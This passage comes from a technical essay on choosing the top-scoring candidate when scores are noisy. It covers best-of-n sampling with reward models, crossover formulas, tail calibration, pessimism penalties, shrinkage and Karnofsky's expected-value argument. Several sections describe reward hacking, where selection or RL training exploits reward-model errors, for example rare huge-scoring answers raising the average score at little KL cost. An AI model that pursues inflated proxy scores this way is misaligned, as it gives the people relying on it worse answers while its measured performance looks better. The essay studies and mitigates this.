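Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a lighter overall tail, meaning a larger b, makes the true value fall faster. This is correct for a given threshold. At a threshold of 20, the candidates who pass have an average true value of 0.05 when b = 2 but 0.0025 when b = 3. However, only 0.25 per cent of candidates pass when b = 3, compared with 5 per cent when b = 2. To leading order, the share who pass and their average true value both equal t^(−(b−1)). A chooser who keeps the top 1 per cent therefore gets an average of about 0.01 whatever b is, so a lighter tail does not lower the average when the share selected is fixed.

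The wide errors of poor candidates are enough to cause the fall in expected true value, even without bias. All the errors in this example are positive, and they are larger on average for poor candidates, but subtracting each candidate's mean error does not prevent the fall. With b = 2, the expected true value then becomes about 1/(t + 1), which is 0.048 at a threshold of 20.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also state in their abstract that dependence does not change the outcome when value and error both have light tails. Their proof covers only the jointly normal case described earlier, with variance a for V, variance b for the error and covariance c, so the error's variance is b − c²/a at every true value. The example with a falling spread of 1.5 − v and the middle-band example by Kwa and colleagues both have light-tailed values and errors, but the expected true value does not behave as the abstract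 suggests in either example.

The proof also assumes that the true value varies more than the error. Without this condition, jointly normal error can do harm through bias alone. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of true value changes the error by −1.5 points on average, so better candidates tend to get lower scores. The earlier ratio (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) is −1/4, so the expected true value falls by a quarter of a point for every extra point of score.

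## How many candidates to compare before picking the top score

The limits in the earlier examples apply to a threshold that rises forever, but a real chooser picks the highest score among n candidates. That score lies near the level that one candidate in n exceeds, so each threshold corresponds roughly to a number of candidates. In the example with an error spread of 1.5 − v, 16 per cent of candidates pass a threshold of 1.5, and those that pass are no better than the pool. Picking the top score therefore starts to do harm at about six candidates. In the example with errors only in a middle band, a chooser would need about 2.5 million candidates to see a score of 10, so the eventual recovery hardly matters.

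### How slowly the top score rises

For a standard normal quantity Z, the probability P(Z > z) is about e^(−z²/2), apart from a factor that changes more slowly. Among n candidates, the expected number above z is then about n · e^(−z²/2). This equals 1 when

z = √(2 ln n),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The best of n normal scores therefore lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean.

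Leaving out the factor makes this approximation an overestimate. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) calculate the exact averages in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* and advise against the approximation "unless n is fantastically large".

| Candidates | Average top score | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 3.53 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |
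| 1,000,000,000 | 6.09 | 6.44 |

For a better estimate, they suggest the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.56/n. This is within 0.03 of the exact average in all these rows.

With normally distributed scores, going from 10,000 candidates to a million raises the top score by only about one standard deviation. The top score grows roughly like √(2 ln n), so doubling it means raising n to the fourth power, for example from 50 candidates to about six million. With power-law scores, the top score grows like n^(1/α), so for α = 3 it doubles with eight times as many candidates. Limits that depend on power-law errors can therefore appear in pools of ordinary size, but those that depend on normal errors may require more candidates than a chooser could assemble.

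OpenAI measures the strength of selection by how far it shifts the distribution of answers, in nats. Best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, shifts it by ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. In OpenAI's work on summarization, reinforcement learning reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers to shift the distribution that far.

### Two groups with different spreads

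The model of Yano and Ishibashi turns this slow growth into an estimate of when selection goes wrong. Suppose that the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μw and standard deviation σw. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers spread more widely, the best wrong answer starts behind the best correct one but rises faster as n grows. The two draw level when

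μc + σc · √(2 ln n) = μw + σw · √(2 ln n).

Collecting the square roots on one side gives √(2 ln n) = (μc − μw) / (σw − σc). Squaring this and solving for n gives

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / 2(σw − σc)² ).

The ratio inside the exponential is z from the previous section, the difference in value divided by the difference in spread, so the crossover is at n* = e^(z²/2). With spreads of 1.5 for wrong answers and 1 for correct ones, n* is about 7 for a mean gap of 1, about 3,000 for a gap of 2 and about 66 million for a gap of 3. A modest increase in the mean gap can therefore move the crossover beyond the number of candidates it is practical to compare.

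Yano and Ishibashi point out that n* is a rough crossover and not the number of answers that gives the highest accuracy. The two numbers can differ greatly. The next table gives exact accuracies for the same two spreads when half of all answers are correct.

| Answers compared | Accuracy, mean gap of 1 | Accuracy, mean gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 61% | 68% |
| 8 | 64% | 85% |
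| 24 | 58% | 87% |
| 100 | 45% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 77% |
| 3,000 | 12% | 72% |

With a gap of 1, the best number of answers to compare is 5, close to the n* of 7. With a gap of 2, the best number is about 25, and comparing 3,000 answers, the n* for that gap, would lower accuracy by 15 percentage points. Accuracy starts to fall once an extra answer is more likely to replace a correct leader with a wrong one than the reverse, which happens long before the best wrong answer catches up on average.

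A better guide is the score at which an answer is most likely to be correct. For a gap of 2, this score is 3.6 points above the mean of the wrong answers, and about one answer in 32 exceeds it. For a gap of 1, it is 1.8 points above that mean, and about one in 6 exceeds it. Those numbers, 32 and 6, are much closer to the best numbers of candidates to compare, 25 and 5.

The means and spreads together give four possible patterns. Comparing two answers instead of one helps if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, which is equivalent to μc > μw for normal scores. The limit for large n depends on the spreads.

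| | Correct answers spread more widely | Wrong answers spread more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers score higher on average | Accuracy rises towards 100% | Accuracy rises, then falls towards 0 |
| Wrong answers score higher on average | Accuracy falls, then rises towards 100% | Accuracy falls towards 0 |

When correct answers have the wider spread, error grows with true value and more candidates eventually help, but the improvement can be slow. Yano and Ishibashi show that the probability of choosing a wrong answer shrinks roughly like n^−(r² − 1), where n is the number of candidates and r = σc/σw, apart from factors that change more slowly. For r = 1.1, halving the failure rate takes about 27 times as many candidates. A perfect checker fails only if every candidate is wrong, so if one answer in ten is correct, every seven extra candidates roughly halve its failure rate.

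### What reward models' scores look like

Yano and Ishibashi tested the model on 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each. The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school word problems), MiniF2F (formal proofs) and CodeContests (programming). Six reward models scored the answers: four from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, and one from the Allen Institute for AI. For each n, they drew n answers from the 10,000, kept the one with the highest score, and averaged the results of 1,000 such draws.

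They report means and variances for three sets of answers, two to MATH and one to GSM8K. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18 combinations of reward model and answer set, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Both exceptions came from the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model on MATH. On GSM8K, RAMO's scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 for correct answers and 1.2 for wrong ones, and correct answers scored 1.2 higher on average. With these figures, the formula gives an n* of about 20. For Skywork's Llama-based model on the same problems, it gives an n* in the billions or higher, because the two standard deviations are nearly equal and correct answers scored 5.3 higher on average.

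The results are similar when counted problem by problem. In 71 per cent of cases, correct answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers had the wider spread, a combination that eventually lowers accuracy as more candidates are compared. For these reward models, error grew with true value in only about a fifth of cases. Correct answers had the wider spread and the higher mean in about 18 per cent, and the wider spread but the lower mean in 1.4 per cent.

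Yet average accuracy kept rising with n. It rose between 32 and 8,192 answers for all four reward models with full results in a table, for example from 33 to 39 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Qwen and from 32 to 34 per cent for the Allen Institute's model. A wider spread among wrong answers therefore doesn't by itself predict that accuracy will decline at any n people use. One reason is that n* is often enormous. Another is that the standard deviation counts low scores as well as high ones. On GSM8K, the scores of wrong answers had a longer tail below the mean than above it for every reward model, so part of their extra spread came from low-scoring answers, which are never selected.

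The normal model is also only approximate. For the language model Pythia-12B's wrong answers to MATH problems, a normal curve passed a test of fit to the scores in 45 per cent of cases with Skywork's Llama-based scoring model, but in only 9 per cent with its 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. A skewed normal curve passed in 67 per cent and 41 per cent of cases, respectively.

On synthetic normal scores, the four patterns appeared where the theory predicts, and Yano and Ishibashi report that n* agreed well with the best number of answers. Given the calculation above, that agreement can't hold for all means and spreads. On the real cases they class as reward hacking, accuracy for the smallest Skywork model fell from 16 to 4 per cent as the number of answers rose from 32 to 8,192. Such falls are partly due to how the cases were chosen. When 8,192 answers are drawn from a pool of 10,000, the pool's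 top-scoring answer is usually among them and gets picked, so each problem's result depends on whether that one answer is correct.

### Stopping without knowing which answers are correct

In use, the answers are not labeled as correct or incorrect, so Yano and Ishibashi fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores seen so far and treat the component with the higher mean as the correct answers. They estimate n* from the fitted means and spreads. Sampling stops once there are at least 32 answers, the number of answers has reached the estimate, and the component with the lower mean is the wider one.

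With a limit of 8,192 answers, this rule cut computation by 21 to 32 per cent for the four tabulated reward models. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points for the Skywork models and rose by 0.7 for the Allen Institute's model. In the reward-hacking cases, the rule reduced the drop in accuracy but did not prevent it. For the smallest Skywork model, accuracy at 8,192 answers was 8 per cent with the rule and 4 per cent without it.

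The rule fails when wrong answers score higher on average and correct ones spread more widely, because it then swaps the two groups and stops before accuracy recovers. This happens in the 1.4 per cent of cases mentioned above. Requiring a mean gap of at least 1 before stopping lowers that figure to 0.4 per cent, but also lowers the share of cases where stopping could help from 71 to 57 per cent.

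### The tail-calibration signal

Gui and colleagues work directly with how good candidates are at each position in the score ranking, without assuming normal scores or two groups. Let Q(u) be the average true value of candidates at score quantile u, so that Q(0.99) describes those at the 99th percentile. The expected true value of the best of n is then

∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

The weight n·u^(n−1) shifts towards the highest percentiles as n grows. With 64 candidates, nearly half the weight lies above the 99th percentile. A reward model can therefore rank most answers well and still fail under selection, because the failure depends on the small part of the ranking at the top.

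Adding one more candidate changes the expected true value by

∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

The factor uⁿ is the probability that the current leader is below quantile u, and 1 − u is the probability that the next candidate is above it. Their product is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so whether adding a candidate helps depends mainly on whether Q is rising or falling around the top 1/n of scores. Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of true value against n never has more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, a chooser can stop at the first n where another candidate no longer helps, since no larger n will do better.

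Their tail-calibration signal is the average Q of the top-scoring candidates minus the average Q of all candidates. For each of the 13 reward models described earlier, which scored 32 answers to every question, they take the share of correct answers among the four highest scorers, subtract the share among all 32, and average the difference over the questions. A negative result means the top four answers are correct less often than the rest. Like best-of-n, the signal depends only on how the answers rank. It predicted which tasks would benefit from a smaller n about as well when they used the top two or top eight answers instead of four.

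### Tests with artificial and real errors

The earlier simulations with a falling error spread provide a check on n*. At the four correlations from 0.5 to 0.8, applying the formula to the best and worst possible candidates gives 2, 3, 7 and 33, while the best simulated results came from 4, 6, 12 and 32 candidates. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, the formula gives about 4,400 and 80 million, well above the 512 candidates in the simulation, which showed no decline at those correlations. The formula ignores all the candidates between the best and worst, so agreement this close shouldn't be expected in general.

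Gui and colleagues tested multiplicative error, U = V · (1 + ε), with true values of either 0 or 1 as well as the symmetric values described earlier. With only 0 and 1, the winner's true value levelled off as n grew. A candidate with a true value of 0 always scores 0, so any positive score belongs to a candidate with a true value of 1. Once the pool contains a positive score, adding more candidates can't raise the winner's true value.

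Another simulation, run for comparison, used errors with a constant spread and power-law tails. With a tail index of 2.5, the best number of candidates was 12 when the score's correlation with true value was 0.5, and 32 when it was 0.95. A more accurate score delayed the decline in the top-scoring candidate's true value but did not prevent it.

They then had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model, write 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems, and four reward models scored the answers. When the reward models saw both question and answer, none showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy as more answers were compared. The one clear decline came from the reward model Tulu-3 8B on MATH when it saw only the answers. The best number of answers to compare dropped from 64 to 4, and accuracy at 256 was 6 percentage points below the peak. The 1 per cent of answers it scored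 highest went from 5 points better than average to 3 points worse. Replacing the question with a placeholder, in the usual message format, brought no clear decline, so the missing question alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy.

Gui and colleagues also used the signal to choose n for the 13 reward models. They split each task's questions into two halves. If the signal was negative on one half, they picked the n between 1 and 32 that worked best there and tested it on the other half. Otherwise they kept n at 32. In the six programming cases described earlier, where the signal was negative, this raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over always comparing 32 answers. The average gain over all 65 combinations was 0.9 points. Four of the six reward models had a statistically clear loss from comparing 32 answers. For three of these four, Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, the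 best n was 1, so a random answer was better on average than any selection by score.

### Evidence from robots

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in simulated robot arms. A model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicted what each would do and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers introduced errors into the predictions by adding noise to the positions of objects or by making the arm respond too strongly or too weakly.

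In tasks near people, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly, the share of attempts completed safely fell from 82 per cent (41 of 50) with 30 proposals to 70 per cent (35 of 50) with 75. Chance could produce this difference, and Khattar and colleagues chose the example because it shows the effect. Over all 60 tasks and the three kinds of error, 75 proposals were still better than one, with 47.0 per cent of attempts completed safely compared with 43.8. A simulator without errors would have raised the 47.0 per cent to 49.8.

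The clearer evidence concerns individual choices. Khattar and colleagues used the same saved situations to compare choosing from only the first 5 proposals with choosing from all 75, rejecting any that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The number of chosen movements that were still unsafe rose from 95 with 5 proposals to 161 with 75. The larger pool created more chances to choose a dangerous movement that the simulator had wrongly predicted to be safe.

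Besides reducing n, one can weaken selection by picking at random with a moderate preference for high scores. With 75 proposals, this raised safe completion from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent when the simulated arm responded too strongly. With noisy positions, the gain was only about one percentage point, and no single degree of preference worked best for every kind of error.

### Choosing n from labelled candidates

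Some theory supports tuning n before trying a more complicated method. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by how often the chosen answer beats another answer from the same language model. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible success rate if the reward model seldom misjudges which of two typical answers is better. Too large an n can still make the result worse. Their measure ignores how much better or worse an answer is, so their proof doesn't settle the matter for someone who cares about average true value.

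In practice, the results above suggest the following procedure:

1. Collect a pool of candidates from the same source as those the score will later rank, and at least as large as the largest n under consideration.
2. Sort them by score and find the true value of those near the top.
3. Calculate the expected true value of the best of n for each n up to the size of the pool.
4. Choose the n at which this peaks, or the smallest n on the plateau if it levels off.
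5. Check the choice on candidates that played no part in making it.

Step 3 doesn't require separate trials for each n. OpenAI describes a calculation that averages over every possible group of n candidates from one pool by weighting each candidate according to its rank. In a pool of 10,000, the top candidate has 10 per cent of the weight for n = 1,000, and the top 22 together have 90 per cent. For n = 100, the top 229 have 90 per cent. A chooser who can carefully measure only a limited number of candidates can therefore take nearly all of them from the highest scorers. That would distort an estimate of σ(v), but the aim here is to find out how good the high scorers are.

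Concentrating the weight near the top also makes the estimate less precise. If half of the top answers to a problem are correct, the estimated accuracy has a standard error of about 11 percentage points for n = 1,000, compared with 3.5 for n = 100. Averaging over a hundred problems reduces these errors to about 1.1 and 0.35 points. Without labels near the top, the estimate has almost no relevant data behind it, however many ordinary candidates the chooser has measured.

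The chooser also cannot safely assume that a rising curve will keep rising beyond the size of the pool. Gui and colleagues show that a fault affecting only the top fraction δ of candidates changes the result of best-of-n by at most n·δ times the range of true values. A fault in the top ten-thousandth can shift the result by at most 1 per cent of that range with 100 candidates, but by 63 per cent with 10,000.

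## Correcting the scores before choosing

A chooser can limit the damage from a faulty score by comparing fewer candidates, and can also correct the scores before choosing. But applying the same increasing function to every score, such as halving it or taking its logarithm, never changes which candidate scores highest.

A full correction replaces each score u with E[V | U = u], the average true value of candidates with that score. If this average rises with u, as it does for a lognormal value and a lognormal factor, the winner stays the same. If the average falls anywhere, the correction can change the choice. In the earlier example with errors only in a middle band, candidates scoring 2 are worth 0.87 on average and those scoring 4 are worth 0.29, so the chooser should prefer a candidate scoring 2. In the example with a normal error of standard deviation e^v, the average true value is about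 3.8 for a score of −100 and about 3.2 for a score of 50, so the chooser should prefer the candidate scoring −100, provided the errors are symmetric.

### When the scale of the scores matters

A transformation also matters when the chooser adds scores together or weighs them against something else. Suppose two reviewers score two projects. One project gets 1 and 100, and the other gets 20 from both. The first has the higher average score, 50.5 compared with 20, but the second has the higher average log score, which corresponds to a score of 20 compared with 10 for the first. If the reviewers' errors are proportional to true value, the log scale is better because errors in log scores have the same spread for every project.

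Correcting the scores can also reverse a choice when projects have different costs. If log V and log M are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, a score of 100 implies an expected true value of 12.8, and a score of 30 implies 7.0. Suppose the first project costs 20 and the second costs 5, in the same units. Using the uncorrected scores, the net gain is 80 for the first project and 25 for the second. After correction, the first has an expected net loss of 7.2 and the second has an expected net gain of 2.0.

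Reinforcement learning for language models also weighs scores against a cost. It usually maximises

E[U] − β · KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in nats how far the trained model's answers have moved from the starting model's, and β is the price of moving. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's scores have a heavy upper tail, training can raise the average score by any amount at almost no cost in KL. The trained model only has to give answers with enormous scores very occasionally.

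This can happen even when error multiplies the true value and the highest scorers are excellent. If the trained model in the lognormal example gives an answer scoring above 10,000 once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves as before, the average score rises by 12.6, with a KL divergence of less than 0.02 nats. The high-scoring answers have an average true value of about 144, but they are so rare that the average true value of all answers rises by only 0.14. With a higher threshold and correspondingly rarer answers, the same rise in score requires even less KL divergence and comes with an even smaller rise in average true value.

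Training on log U instead avoids this. The best policy then multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to U^(1/β). In the same example, β = 1 raises the average true value 2.7-fold and uses 1 nat, while β = 0.5 raises it 7.4-fold and uses 4 nats. The drawback is that an even chance of 1 or 100 has the same average log score as a certain 10, so the model isn't trained to prefer the gamble, although the gamble's average value is five times as high.

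Kwa and colleagues note that compressing the reward can be harmless when the reward is not the true goal anyway, as in research on Atari games, where programs learn from changes in game score clipped to between −1 and 1. They also warn against applying a bounded function to the average score instead of to each answer's score. Once the average is high, raising it further gains little, so training does better by reducing KL. With heavy-tailed scores, every near-optimal model is then about as good as the starting one.

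### Shrinking scores of different precision

A chooser who knows that some scores are more precise than others can use this to improve the ranking. Suppose that true values are normal with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that a candidate's score u has a normal error with known standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, the candidate's expected true value is

(μ/τ² + u/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²).

This is an average of μ and u, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Statisticians call the correction shrinkage because it pulls each score towards the mean. It pulls imprecise scores further. With μ = 0 and τ = 1, a score of 3 with s = 1 shrinks to 1.5, and a score of 4 with s = 2 shrinks to 0.8, so the option with the lower original score now ranks higher.

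The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate similarly adds ten imaginary reviews, at the site's average of 3.66 stars, to every beer's real ones. Three five-star reviews then give a rating of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70. The rule matches the formula above if the number of imaginary reviews equals the variance of individual reviews divided by the variance of true quality between beers. BeerAdvocate doesn't justify using ten this way. It apparently once used a larger number, and when it lowered the number, lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream ones at the top of its list.

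*The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* recommends making this kind of adjustment before choosing, so that the corrected values determine the ranking.

### Karnofsky's argument against large estimates

The BeerAdvocate example comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* (2011). Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and was arguing against donors who pick the charity with the highest rough estimate of good done per dollar. Such donors are vulnerable to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless given a few dollars. If the number is large enough, paying looks worthwhile however unlikely the stranger is to carry out the threat.

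Karnofsky supposes that the value of one's possible actions is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone then estimates that an action is worth X, but so roughly that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X. Karnofsky represents this by an error with standard deviation X. The shrinkage formula gives

(X/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1),

which is slightly less than 1/X. An estimate of 10 is therefore worth 0.1, and an estimate of 100 is worth 0.01. The corrected value is highest at X = 1 and falls from there, so larger claims deserve less weight. A donor who instead assumes a 99.99 per cent chance that the estimate is worthless still values the action at 0.0001X, which grows without limit as the claim grows.

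### Making the spread follow the true value

Karnofsky's error grows with the size of the estimate. To see how much this matters, keep the same distribution of true values but let the error's standard deviation be |v|, the size of the true value. The density of V among actions with an estimate of u is then proportional to

exp(−v²/2) · (1/|v|) · exp(−(u − v)² / 2v²).

For positive v, setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

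v⁴ + v² + u·v = u².

For u = 10, the solution is 2.8. Actions with this estimate are worth slightly more on average, 2.9, and 95 per cent of them are worth between about 2.1 and 4.0.

| Estimate | Corrected value, spread equal to the estimate | Likeliest value, spread equal to the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 9.7 |

The two models disagree because a worthless action can get a large estimate much more easily in one than in the other. In Karnofsky's model, an estimate of 10 comes with a standard deviation of 10 whatever the action is worth. An action worth 3 is then only 1.3 times as likely to get that estimate as one worth 0, so the estimate barely helps to tell them apart. If the standard deviation instead equals the true value, an action worth 1 needs an error of nine standard deviations to reach 10, while one worth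 3 needs 2.3. The action worth 3 is then about 10¹⁶ times as likely to get an estimate of 10.

Karnofsky's wording can fit either model. He writes that the right figure "could easily be 0 or 2X", which describes how true values vary at a given estimate, but the formula uses the spread of estimates at a given true value. Grouping by score measures the first quantity and grouping by true value measures the second, and the two can behave very differently.

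Karnofsky's model is more realistic for the mugger, because anyone can easily name a huge number. Proportional error is more plausible for a careful calculation that multiplies several uncertain quantities. A mixture of the two kinds of error gives results in between. Suppose the error is proportional for 99 per cent of estimates, but for the other 1 per cent it has a standard deviation of 10 regardless of the action's value. An estimate of 10 then implies an expected value of 0.6. If only one estimate in a thousand is of the second kind, the expected value is 2.0. A small share of careless or dishonest estimates is therefore enough to restore most of Karnofsky's scepticism.

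A similar pattern can arise when the chooser doesn't know how noisy each score is. *How much do you believe your results* discusses treating the standard deviation of an experiment's noise as unknown, with a lognormal distribution. Suppose its logarithm is standard normal and unrelated to true value, as in the earlier comparison that assigned the e^v errors to candidates at random. The expected true value then falls from 0.84 at a score of 3 to 0.30 at 10 and 0.05 at 100, because an extreme score is mainly evidence of a noisy measurement.

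### Objections and replies

One reader objected that Karnofsky's illustrations combine a prior and an estimate that cannot both be right. In one, true values and errors both have standard deviation 1 and the estimate is 10. Shrinkage gives 5, but an estimate that high would occur about once in a trillion times, so the sensible reaction is to doubt the model. Another reader replied that the charts were artificial examples meant to make the adjustment visible. The objection doesn't affect the mugging argument, because an estimate of 10 is unremarkable when the error spread is 10. It does apply to the last row of the table under proportional error. A score of 100 would require an action almost ten standard deviations better than average, and anyone who saw one should question the model before believing the 9.7.

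Several readers doubted that a normal distribution suits the problem. Preventing an asteroid strike, for example, either saves the world or does nothing, and is very unlikely to kill billions. Karnofsky replied that he meant the error in the estimate of expected value, which often depends on a wild guess at a probability. Another objection was that even a 0.0001 chance that the prior has a heavy tail, perhaps with infinite variance, would make the mugging work again. But if the error's spread equals the claim, the corrected value returns to the prior mean as the claim grows for any prior with a finite mean, since all moderate true values become equally likely to produce the claim. Infinite variance alone is therefore not enough to make the mugging work, although a heavy tail does slow the return.

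In another example, one reader imagined a free hand of poker against Warren Buffett for a billion dollars, and found it preposterous that a $100 prize could be worth more. Another reader answered that it could be, since someone who offers a billion is more likely to be a charlatan. The disagreement is again about whether worthless offers can come with large promises.

In the discussion on GiveWell's blog (2011), Toby Ord of the charity Giving What We Can agreed that donors should adjust estimates. Ord defended maximising expected value, but distinguished it from doing so with unadjusted estimates. Ord also noted that the cost-effectiveness of health programmes isn't exactly lognormal, because some do harm and others save more money than they cost. Guy Srinivasan found a mistake in the lognormal version of the argument, which assumed that the error factor had a mean of 1 and that its logarithm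 had a mean of 0. Both can't be true if the factor varies. After recalculating with a mean of 1, Srinivasan still found that very uncertain estimates rarely justify high corrected values.

David Barry showed how much the choice of prior matters. Barry assumed that a published estimate of $100 per life saved described a charity in the top 5 per cent. If the middle 95 per cent of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, the typical charity spends about $4,500 per life saved. If the factor is 10, it spends about $260. Barry later noted that the $100 estimate also needed adjusting.

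Karnofsky sees such difficulties as a reason to rely on judgement and several independent lines of evidence instead of an explicit formula. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) notes that the writer Luke Muehlhauser called the Bayesian solution "straightforward", while Karnofsky saw serious obstacles to applying it formally. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a 2013 reply, disputes what the adjustment implies for charities that try to prevent human extinction. Karnofsky agreed with its title and denied ever believing that a prior rules out very high estimates.

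### When noisier scores belong to better candidates

With many candidates, a chooser can estimate the prior from the scores themselves, an approach called empirical Bayes. The standard version assumes that a candidate's true value is unrelated to the precision of its score, and shrinks every score towards the overall mean. Jiafeng Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, argues that this assumption is often doubtful and that real data often contradict it.

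Chen's main application uses estimates, for each US census tract, of how well children from poor families who grew up there do as adults. The estimates are noisy for tracts with few poor families, but these tracts also tend to be better places for poor children to grow up. Standard shrinkage therefore pulls their estimates strongly towards an average that is too low for them.

Suppose half of all tracts have scores whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, and their true values average 0. The other half have errors with a standard deviation of 3, and their true values average 2. Within each half, true values have a standard deviation of 1, so across all tracts they have a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. If a tract from each half scores 3, standard shrinkage towards the overall mean gives 2.3 for the precisely measured tract and 1.4 for the noisy one. Shrinking each score towards the mean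 of its own half, using the variance within that half, gives 1.5 and 2.1, so the noisy tract is chosen instead.

Chen's method, CLOSE, does this without dividing the candidates into groups:

1. Estimate how the mean and standard deviation of true values change with the score's error spread s. The average score at each s estimates the mean, and the variance of the scores minus s² estimates the variance of the true values.
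2. Subtract this mean from each score and divide by this standard deviation, so that all candidates are on a common scale.
3. Estimate the distribution of true values on that scale.
4. Shrink each score using this distribution, and convert the result back to the original scale.

The method assumes that the mean and standard deviation of true values can change with s, but that the shape of their distribution does not. Chen proves that the method stays reasonably accurate even if this assumption is wrong. In the application, the tracts that CLOSE selected had substantially higher average mobility than those that standard shrinkage selected.

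CLOSE requires a known error spread for every candidate. Survey estimates come with standard errors, but a reward model usually gives a single number. If σ(v) rose strictly with true value and the chooser knew each candidate's spread exactly, the chooser could determine the true value from the spread without using the score.

### Penalising uncertain scores

When the spread is unknown, the chooser can look for a sign that a score is unreliable and subtract a penalty. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-n. They replace the reward model's score r with

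r − λ · α,

where α measures how unusual the answer is and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers call this pessimism, because it treats an uncertain score as if it were near the low end of its plausible range.

Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, and α is the network's squared prediction error. The network learns from ordinary answers that the language model gave to training problems, so no one has to label which answers are correct. Its error is small for familiar kinds of answers and large for unusual ones.

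They tested the method with answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, comparing up to 512 answers. The small network was trained only on GSM8K, so MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) and BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) tested it on unfamiliar material. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy at 512.

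| Benchmark | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model worked best. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model being unreliable on problems unlike its training data.

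The small network's training target and size both affected accuracy. When it was trained to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 answers never exceeded 75 per cent. Larger predictors fitted the representation more closely but gave slightly lower accuracy, apparently because they also predicted unusual answers well.

Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That answer also lacked the required format, which appeared in the network's training examples. In another, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first.

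### When the penalty backfires

Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified linear model, where the reward model's errors come only from features that don't affect the true reward. Unusual values of those features inflate the score without making an answer better, so penalizing unusual values removes mostly error. If error grows with true value, the same penalty removes good candidates.

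Suppose a pool contains one candidate worth 1, whose score has a normal error with standard deviation 1.5, and nine candidates worth 0, whose scores have normal errors with standard deviation 0.5. Without a penalty, the best candidate gets the top score 57 per cent of the time. Subtracting λ times each candidate's standard deviation from its score reduces this to 31 per cent for λ = 1, 13 per cent for λ = 2 and 4 per cent for λ = 3. Choosing at random would select the best candidate 10 per cent of the time.

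With enough candidates, the wider errors of the good ones overcome a fixed penalty, but the effect grows slowly. In a pool of 1,000 with the same proportions, a good candidate has the highest score about 55 per cent of the time under a penalty with λ = 3, and almost always without a penalty.

Yu and colleagues criticise methods that keep the selected answers statistically close to the model's usual ones, because these can exclude better but slightly unusual answers. Their own penalty carries the same risk. It suits school mathematics, where correct solutions usually look alike. But when a grader is looking for an original proof or an exceptional research proposal, the best candidates could have the largest α.

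A labelled sample can show whether typical candidates are worse than average before the penalty does any damage. The chooser picks the candidate with the smallest α, ignoring its score, and compares the results with random picks. In all three benchmarks above, this rule was more accurate than the reward model at its best. The reward model's best was at least as accurate as a random pick, because the comparison included taking just one answer, which is the same as picking at random. Typical answers were therefore better than average in these tests. If typical candidates in the labelled sample turn out to be worse than average, the chooser should try λ = 0 and negative values, which add a bonus for uncertainty, and keep whichever value works best on candidates held back for checking.

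## Selection under proportional error in cattle breeding and astronomy

Dairy breeders and astronomers have long picked extreme cases using scores whose errors tend to grow with the quantity measured. Both can check their choices later, breeders by measuring the milk a bull's daughters produce, and astronomers by measuring a galaxy cluster's mass from how strongly its gravity bends the light of galaxies behind it.

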